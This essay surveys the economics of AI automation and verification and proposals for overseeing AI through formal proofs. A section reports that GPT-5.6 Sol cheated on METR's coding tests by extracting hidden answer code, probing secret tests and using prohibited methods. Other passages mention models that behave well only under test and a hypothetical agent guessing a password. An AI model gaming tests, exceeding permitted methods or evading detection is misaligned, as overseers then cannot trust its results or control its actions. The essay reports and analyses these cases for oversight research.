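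In the model, firms automate a task if automation costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it if verification costs no more than their checking budget. These two conditions give four zones, shown here with illustrative examples.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching payments to a bank statement |
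| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a corporate strategy |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Laying a level floor |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Settling a feud in a family firm |

The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose AI can do seven of ten tasks cheaply, people can afford to verify five, and four are in both groups. The verifiable share is then 40 per cent, and the other three tasks that AI can do are in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues also define a "measurability gap", which is seven minus five, or two tasks. They acknowledge that this can understate the problem, because a task that people can check but AI can't do cancels out one that AI does unchecked.

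In this model, only verified AI work adds to output, while unverified work consumes resources and builds up hidden risk. This is a strong assumption, since plenty of unchecked work is correct.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Computing power can grow quickly, but people gain the experience needed to check results largely by doing routine work. In the simplified version of the model, if AI takes over half of that work and nothing replaces it as practice, experience eventually falls by half and the cost of checking doubles. Catalini and colleagues therefore predict that profits will move to people and firms that can check results, keep reliable records of outcomes or insure customers against failure.

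### How easily cheap work replaces expensive work

Scarcity alone doesn't guarantee that spending will move to the hard-to-check tasks, because customers may find ways to need less of them. Economists measure how readily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent.

With an elasticity of 0, firms must use the inputs in fixed proportions, as with cars and steering wheels. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of code leads firms to use about 0.5 per cent more code for each hour of judgement. The price falls faster than the quantity rises, so code takes a smaller share of spending. With an elasticity of 1, the two changes cancel out and the shares stay the same. Above 1, code takes a larger share as its relative price falls.

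In the software project, 60 per cent of the cost is checkable. Let *p* be the price of checkable work as a fraction of its original price, and let *σ* be the elasticity. If the elasticity is the same at all prices, the cost of a project, as a fraction of its original cost, is

```
(0.6 × p^(1−σ) + 0.4)^(1/(1−σ))
```

If checkable work becomes free and *σ* is below 1, the term with *p* disappears, leaving 0.4^(1/(1−*σ*)). This equals 0.40 for fixed proportions (*σ* = 0) and 0.4², or 0.16, for an elasticity of 0.5. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *p*^0.6, which approaches zero as *p* does.

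The cost can fall below 0.40 because free code can replace some of the judgement. The firm can build twenty versions and see which one customers use, rather than debate what they want. At an elasticity of 0.5, it buys only 40 per cent as much judgement per project as before.

| Elasticity | Cost if checkable work is 90% cheaper | Hard-to-check share of that cost | Cost if checkable work is free |
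|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 87% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 40% | Approaches 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 6% | Approaches 0 |

The hard-to-check share rises above its original 40 per cent only when the elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of 2, most of the money goes to the checkable work, even though that work has become cheaper.

Catalini and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between measurable and non-measurable work at 1, which they describe as a tractable baseline. In their model, non-measurable work therefore keeps a constant share of the value of all human and AI labour, however cheap AI becomes. People who do it can still earn more, because the total grows. Within measurable work, AI and people are perfect substitutes, so a growing part of the value of measurable work goes to AI. Human earnings would then come mostly from non-measurable work, but value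 would shift from measurable to non-measurable work only if the elasticity were below 1.

The conclusion that economic value lies in the hard-to-check parts also depends partly on how the model defines its terms. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a unit test replaces a reviewer, the model counts it as measurable work, so the non-measurable category only ever contains work that nobody has yet learned to measure.

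### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume a much lower elasticity of substitution, 0.3, between the tasks that make up production. They call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity is below 1, because a shortage of one task then limits total output however much of the others gets done. At 0.3, making the checkable 60 per cent of the software project free would cut the project's cost to 27 per cent of its original level.

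*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard operation on a table of numbers. Computers do this extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Anyone can confirm an inverse by multiplying it by the original matrix, though no such test shows that the matrix was worth inverting.

Jones and Tonetti base their figure on research into how easily machines replace labour. They cite an average elasticity of 0.3 from a review of many estimates, and values between 0.4 and 0.7 from newer studies. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates include firms' freedom to automate more tasks.

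Their other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, while computing power has grown enormously and its price has fallen sharply. We would expect this decline if the elasticity were below 1. But computing was also getting cheaper when the share rose, so price isn't the only influence. The share may have risen because computers were taking over additional tasks.

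Neither piece of evidence measures substitution between checkable and hard-to-check work. Machines have long done some hard-to-check work, and people do a lot of easily checked work. The estimates make an elasticity below 1 plausible for the software project, but they don't establish it.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87 per cent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. The weak links, the tasks not yet automated, would soon have limited the gains from better machines. By the same logic, extending cheap checks to new work may be worth more than making already cheap work cheaper. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the free part of the software project grows from 60 to 80 per cent, the cost falls from 0.16 to 0.04.

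In their projections, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI follows past patterns. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and its long-range results depend on assumptions about how quickly new ideas lead to more automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to their different views on weak links.

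### When quality multiplies

A job can also have weak links because poor work on one task spoils the rest. Imas gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automating one task gives workers more time for the others. Suppose an analyst has 40 hours for a report that needs calculations and judgement. The quality of each part is the hours spent on it divided by 40, and the quality of the report is the product of the two. If the analyst spends 20 hours on each part, the report's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

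Now a machine does the calculations at a quality of 0.4, below the analyst's 0.5. The analyst spends all 40 hours on judgement and reaches a quality of 1 there, so the report scores 0.4. Someone who compared the machine and the analyst on calculations alone would have rejected the machine and missed this gain.

If a report's value is the quality of its calculations multiplied by the quality of the analyst's judgement, then a machine that raises the quality of the calculations from 0.5 to 1 doubles the value of each improvement in judgement. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. They also conclude that measures of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task, will overstate job losses.

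The argument applies to whichever tasks people still do. Those tasks are often hard to check, but they don't have to be. If a robot can't yet unload a van, unloading can be the bottleneck, even though anyone can see whether the van is empty.

### Saying what is wanted

Even with perfect checking, someone still has to decide what the work should achieve. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of decisions, some of which are "novel" because the AI can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide up the work. Liang assumes that each takes time in proportion to the size of the task. A better AI then reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

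Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions. An AI that learned the person's preferences during the task would need less and less instruction, and one high-level decision can settle many smaller ones. The more distinctive claim is that a check shows whether an answer is right but not what the person wanted.

One of Liang's own formulas gives checks a larger role. Suppose a task has 1,000 decisions, 300 of them novel, and specifying each novel decision takes one unit of effort. Without automatic checks, the task takes 370 units: 300 for specifying the novel decisions, 50 for checking and 20 for coordination. If perfect checks removed only the checking effort, 320 units would remain. But Liang also assumes that an AI with a perfect check can resolve 80 per cent of the novel decisions by itself, which reduces the total to 80 units.

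Which figure is more realistic depends on whether the tests already exist. If they do, as when Sumner ported Bun to Rust, the AI can keep trying until its code passes. If someone first has to write a test for each novel decision, much of the work remains, because writing the tests is a way of specifying what is wanted.

The work left to people may also shrink over time. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which activity produces data as a by-product, and data from one task can help machines do others. Under some conditions the economy eventually automates everything, but people's share of tasks falls only as a power law. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 40 per cent after ten years, it would be 20 per cent after twenty years and 10 per cent after forty.

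In their model, when the economy can keep accumulating capital, growth explodes but wages stagnate in the long run. Pay may therefore not rise even if human work is scarce and the last tasks people do are essential to production.

### Evidence from software

Programming is a good test of the argument because AI has made checkable work much easier there. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads showed no corresponding increase.

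A weak link could explain this. Suppose coding accounts for 60 per cent of the cost of a release, and the other inputs stay the same. If coding output rises to 2.8 times its original level, the constant-elasticity model predicts 30 per cent more releases when the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other inputs is about 0.23. The increase would be 63 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 86 per cent with an elasticity of 1.

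But the 60 per cent is an assumption. If writing code accounts for only about a quarter of the cost of a release, an elasticity of 1 also predicts 30 per cent more releases. The study therefore can't distinguish a low elasticity from a small coding share without better data on release costs. Activity is also an imperfect measure of useful code, since a programmer can make more changes without achieving more.

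The gap doesn't show that checking is the bottleneck either. Developers may be waiting for reviews, but they may also lack good ideas or have no reason to release more often. Flat downloads suggest that many of the extra releases didn't fill an unmet need. Someone would need to record how long changes spend at each stage to find out which explanation is right.

### Why pay is a poor guide

If hard-to-check work is more valuable, it might already pay better. Some comparisons in the RL Feasibility Index suggest that it does, but the index's overall link with pay changed between versions of the study.

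Even if hard-to-check work clearly paid more, that wouldn't show that it had more economic value, because pay depends on how many people can and will do a job, and on licences, training and bargaining power. Nursery work, for example, pays badly, although parents care a great deal about how well a nursery worker is bringing up their child and find it hard to tell.

Being hard to check can raise the pay for work without making the work more valuable. In the fund manager example, investors may need 16 years of results to tell skill from luck, and until then an unskilled manager can charge the same fees as a skilled one. A reliable early test of skill would lower the unskilled manager's income without leaving investors worse off.

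Present salaries also reflect the fact that people still do most of the checkable work. The argument is about what happens after that work becomes cheap, so the useful evidence would be how pay has changed within jobs that AI has already partly automated.

### The case for the checkable part

AI companies already earn large revenues from coding, where tests do much of the checking. Catalini and colleagues themselves observe that the first widely used AI products made things people can judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. A company deciding what to build next might reasonably choose a large existing market over a scarce skill that nobody can yet automate.

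These revenues are possible even if the share of spending that goes to code is falling. Suppose code becomes 90 per cent cheaper and the software project needs the same amount as before. Spending on code falls from $60,000 to $6,000, but if an AI company replaces human programmers, its revenue rises from nothing to $6,000. Customers may also order more projects, but total spending on code would return to its original level only if they ordered ten times as many. That is unlikely for payroll software but possible for small programs that nobody would previously have paid for.

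The hard-to-check part may also shrink because checking takes less work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs in which AI performs several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result. For instance, AI might find the data, run the analysis and draft a report, and a data analyst would then check only the report.

Suppose each of three steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and every check costs $10. If the analyst checks each step and repeats it until it passes, checking costs about $32 on average. If she checks only the final report and repeats all three steps whenever it fails, checking costs about $12. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking only the report costs $80 on average, compared with $60 for checking each step, because the report fails so often. Better AI can therefore make checking cheaper even if the checks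 themselves don't improve.

Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in records of how firms use AI. Steps done by AI tend to be next to one another, and a given step is more likely to go to AI in a workflow where its neighbours do too. But the saving depends on the final report being no harder to check when AI has also done the earlier steps. If the AI fetched last year's data by mistake, the analyst may not notice when reading a well-written report.

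Using another AI as the checker also lowers the cost. Catalini and colleagues warn that the share of work that appears verified can then rise while actual quality falls, because the two systems may make the same mistakes. For example, the automatic judge that accepted far too much freelance work from newer models became less reliable even though no one had changed it.

### When nobody checks

Checking work is worth its cost only if it prevents a larger expected loss. Suppose 5 per cent of product descriptions contain a mistake, each mistake costs a shop $20, and a reviewer who would catch them all charges $5 per description. The expected loss is $1 per description, so the shop should publish without a review. For a building plan with the same error rate and a possible loss of $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000, so a thorough review is worthwhile.

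The person who decides whether to check may not bear the whole loss from a failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to AI, or pass it to AI and check the result. The table applies the paper's illustrative settings to a worker whose effort for doing the task by hand is set at 2.5. The scores combine the benefits of success with the losses from failure and the effort spent.

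| Choice | Chance of success | Worker's score | Employer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checked by a skilled checker | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A skilled checker chooses to check, and both the worker and the employer gain. For a worker who is poor at finding mistakes, checking takes more effort than it is worth, so the worker's best choice is to submit the AI's work unchecked, which leaves the employer worse off than before AI arrived. In this example the employer does 3.6 points better with the skilled checker, which supports the view that firms will pay for the ability to check. An employer could also change the outcome by making the worker bear more of the loss when the work fails.

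Insurance lets buyers accept unchecked work even when a single mistake would be expensive. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 jobs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 loss. It should expect to pay about $100,000, and will rarely pay more than twice that. A modest premium on each job covers the risk without anyone having to inspect the work.

If all the jobs use the same AI model, their failures may not be independent. A 1 per cent chance that one hidden flaw ruins every job has the same expected cost of $100,000, but the insurer would owe $10 million if it happened. To set a premium, the insurer would need to know how likely such a flaw is, and it couldn't learn this from a long record of small, unrelated claims. It would probably have to test the model and add the cost to the premium.

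## Where oversight by proof could apply

An insurer can work with a model's average failure rate, but a customer who relies on one answer needs to know whether that answer is right. If a model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests, a student who gets an answer from it can't tell whether that answer is among the 10 per cent it gets wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training "self-proving models", which prove each answer to a fixed verifier.

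### How a self-proving model works

Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model gives this answer and adds two more numbers, 1 and −1, as the proof. The verifier then checks two things:

- 53 divides both 212 and 159.
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The division shows that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and the sum shows that no larger number does, because any common divisor must also divide 212 − 159, which is 53. A model that gave 1 as the answer would pass the division check but could not pass the sum check, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

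This verifier is sound on every input, however the model behaves. More generally, Amit and colleagues allow a small probability *s* that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. They measure the model by its "verifiability" *β*, the share of questions on which it convinces the verifier. The model is then right on at least *β* − *s* of the questions. Because verifiability is an average, the model can fail to prove its answer to any particular question, but the verifier's guarantee holds for each answer it accepts.

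The researchers trained a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In one method, the model imitates proofs that the verifier accepts. In another, it writes its own proofs and learns from the accepted ones. The most successful method adds the intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples. The model writes these steps before its proof, and the verifier does not receive them.

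| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then learning from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the model trained by plain imitation gets about 988 right but proves only 603. The user can rely on those 603, but has to reject about 385 right answers along with the 12 wrong ones. Trying again is safe because this verifier rejects every wrong answer, however many attempts the model makes, whereas an incomplete test suite might eventually accept one.

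An ordinary program computes greatest common divisors instantly, so the experiment shows only that the training can work. The present method would also need a separate model for each new task. But Amit and colleagues point out that the definition also covers models that write formal proofs in systems such as Lean, and those models have already done far harder work.

### Longer proofs and a fixed verifier

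Later work shows that a sound verifier doesn't make a model useful. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model wrote complete proofs for 218 problems and none passed, although it predicted each piece of text with 96 per cent accuracy. On a separate set of 20 problems, it got each number in a proof right about 79 per cent of the time, and a proof contained about 15 numbers. If the errors were independent, about 3 per cent of proofs would have every number right, so six or seven of the 218 should have passed. None did, probably because the proofs contained other mistakes or the problems were harder.

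A model can improve by learning why the verifier rejected its proofs. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) describes a system that does this without an answer key. Every answer it accepts is right, but nothing guarantees how quickly the number of accepted answers will grow.

Learning to write proofs may also reduce a model's accuracy, as it did slightly in the divisor experiment. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests having one model solve the problem and training another to turn the solution into a checkable proof with the same answer.

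Oversight by proof requires someone to build a fixed, sound verifier for the task. *LLM2Cert* (2026) shows one way to do this. People first use Lean to prove that any certificate meeting certain conditions establishes the desired property. A language model then proposes certificates, and Lean or an automatic solver checks them against the conditions. The system never weakens the statement it is trying to prove, so it can't succeed by proving an easier one.

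The verifier must also do less work than the task requires, or the user might as well do the task. Nobody can write such a verifier for the advice in the café memo. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the verifier instead of writing it by hand, which could extend the method to more tasks. But a trained verifier may have weak spots that a prover can learn to exploit.

### The output, the specification and the conduct

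Suppose a bakery asks an AI agent for the cheapest way to supply ten shops from two kitchens. The agent returns a plan with dual weights, which prove that no cheaper plan fits the table of costs, supplies and orders. There are three things the bakery might want a proof of:

- **The output meets the specification.** The dual weights prove this.
- **The specification matches what the bakery wants.** If the table doesn't say that one shop needs its bread by seven, the plan may deliver it at noon, and the proof is still valid.
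- **The agent did nothing else on the way.** If the agent guessed a supplier's password to look up fuel prices, the proof is still valid.

Proofs can help a little with the specification. The bakery could ask for a proof that its table guarantees every shop a delivery by seven, and a failure to prove it would expose the missing rule. But somebody has to think of asking, because what people want isn't written down for a verifier to compare with the table. AI isn't yet a reliable substitute for that person, as the SWE-Proof audits of AI-written specifications showed.

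People can prove some things about an agent's conduct if they can list the actions it is permitted to take. For example, a verified operating system can block all network access for a program. But an agent that needs the network to look up prices can also use it to guess passwords, so the list would have to distinguish between uses of the same connection.

*Sable* (2026) presents a cryptographic method for proving that a particular language model, with particular weights (its internal numbers), produced a given output. This would catch a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model. It wouldn't show that the output was correct, or what happened when other software carried out the model's commands. Each proof leaks information about the weights, and an outsider could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 proofs, so the method is suitable only for models whose weights are already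 public.

### When a model cheats

The difference between output and conduct greatly affected a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

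The model often exploited faults in the test or used methods the task prohibited. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
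| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An answer copied from that code could be correct, and a sound verifier would be right to accept it. In another task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. If it used that information to write a program that passed those tests but failed elsewhere, requiring a proof of correctness would have exposed the fault. METR doesn't say how many of the cheating attempts produced correct work, so it's unclear how much the range would have narrowed with better verifiers.

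A user who only wants a common divisor may not care how the model found it, but an employer deciding whether to give the model a month's work and access to customers' files has good reason to. At present, evidence about a model's conduct comes mainly from monitoring. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour, but warned that a future model that showed much less of it might have learned to avoid detection.

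### Projects with some certified steps

Most projects combine steps that have a sound verifier with steps that don't. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, and all ten must be right. The chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If six of the steps come with certificates, and the agent repeats each one until it passes, only four steps can still go wrong, and the chance rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

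The gain may be smaller in practice. AI training concentrates on work that is easy to check, so AI is probably already best at the steps that have certificates. If each of the four steps without certificates is right only 80 per cent of the time, certifying the other six raises the chance of success from 30 to 41 per cent. Improving those four steps to 90 per cent instead would raise it to 48 per cent.

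A certified step can also inherit a mistake from an earlier one. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates for the calculations that ordinary software performs on a model's output. These certificates don't check whether the output itself is correct. If a model misreads a $4,100 invoice as $1,400, a certificate can show that the software added 20 per cent tax correctly, but the total of $1,680 is still wrong.

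When failures differ in cost, the order of certification matters. Let *p* be the chance that a step is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody notices, and *c* the cost of certifying it. If the budget won't cover every step for which *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, a good rule is to start with the steps that have the highest *p* × *L* ÷ *c*. The bakery's figures might look like this:

| Step | Chance of error | Loss | Expected loss | Cost to certify | Loss avoided per dollar |
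|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up orders | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $20 | $5 |
| Planning deliveries | 5% | $10,000 | $500 | $250 | $2 |
| Software that stops ovens overheating | 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $10 |
| Forecasting demand | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 | No certificate | – |

The oven software comes first even though its certificate is the most expensive. Demand forecasting has no certificate and the second-largest expected loss, so the bakery's best reviewers should probably spend their time on it. If an error in any step would ruin the whole project, *L* is the same for every step, and the order depends only on *p* ÷ *c*.

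The loss should include only the harm an error does after people have had their usual chance to notice it. A shop that receives half the bread it ordered will call the bakery the same morning, but a fault in the oven software may go unnoticed until it causes a fire.

### The case for guaranteed safety

A proof about the oven software doesn't cover a broken thermometer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees that include such physical effects. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the oven, the world model would include how fast it heats and how thermometers fail. The guarantee could limit the probability of overheating rather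 than rule it out.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A million miles without an accident is limited evidence that a driverless car is safe, because the record may stop being relevant if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

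Advocates of oversight by proof cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for models and calculation but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and tests of materials.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, proposing computer hardware that runs a program only with a proof that the program follows agreed rules. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make and release a virus. The chips, the DNA-synthesis machine and the drones would all require proofs, so the attack could fail at any of several stages. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

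Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs that carry proofs to be mostly ordinary code, since neural networks are too messy to verify easily. AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as code with proofs. In 2023 they thought that writing the code and proving it correct were the hard parts, and they wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI's help. AI has since become much better at proof, as the 30-hour formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. This makes their plan more plausible, and the main obstacles are now the specification and the world model.

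### What the critics say

Critics object that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that the description may be wrong or incomplete. Engineers used formal tools to check part of the landing system for NASA's Perseverance rover. These checks could rule out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor or unexpected conditions on Mars.

For the most serious threats, it may be impossible to write an adequate description. Proving that a DNA-synthesis machine can't make anything harmful seems to require a model of what every possible sequence could do inside a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It argues that AI that writes verified software is welcome but can't replace other safety work, and that building only such tools, instead of generally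 capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

A laboratory that buys a synthesis machine with a safety proof would also need to know that the machine's circuits are the ones the proof describes, with no defects or hidden additions. That requires physical inspection, possibly repeated for as long as the machine is in use.

Supporters reply that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. Engineers can also use a cautious world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one that overestimates the possible effects where this is feasible. A synthesis machine could reject every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and proving that its software enforces the list requires no knowledge of biology. Experts would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine would reject a new vaccine until they approved it.

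Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest starting with problems that have simpler specifications, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This would be valuable, and much of it looks achievable. But such a proof wouldn't rule out an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password, because that attacker has valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that even the most powerful AI can't prove a falsehood. This is true of logic, but a faulty checker can accept a bogus proof, as the bug in Lean shows.

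Both sides want more verified software, so they agree more than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over how many dangerous actions have to pass through a point where a simple rule would stop them. Synthesis machines and the software that controls drones are such points, and a proof there could help regardless of what the AI intended. A misleading message to a voter may not pass through any such point, because nobody has a precise specification of "misleading" that a machine could enforce.

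### Work without a sound verifier

For work of that sort, overseers have weaker methods. In debate, two models defend different answers before a human or AI judge, which helps only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *Trust but Verify* explains that human review works only while the reviewer can recognise errors before becoming too tired to continue. Audits let outsiders examine a model and its developer's records. However, METR warns against treating its own report as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on confidential information. Liability makes a company pay for the harm its system causes, which encourages care if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to compensate them.
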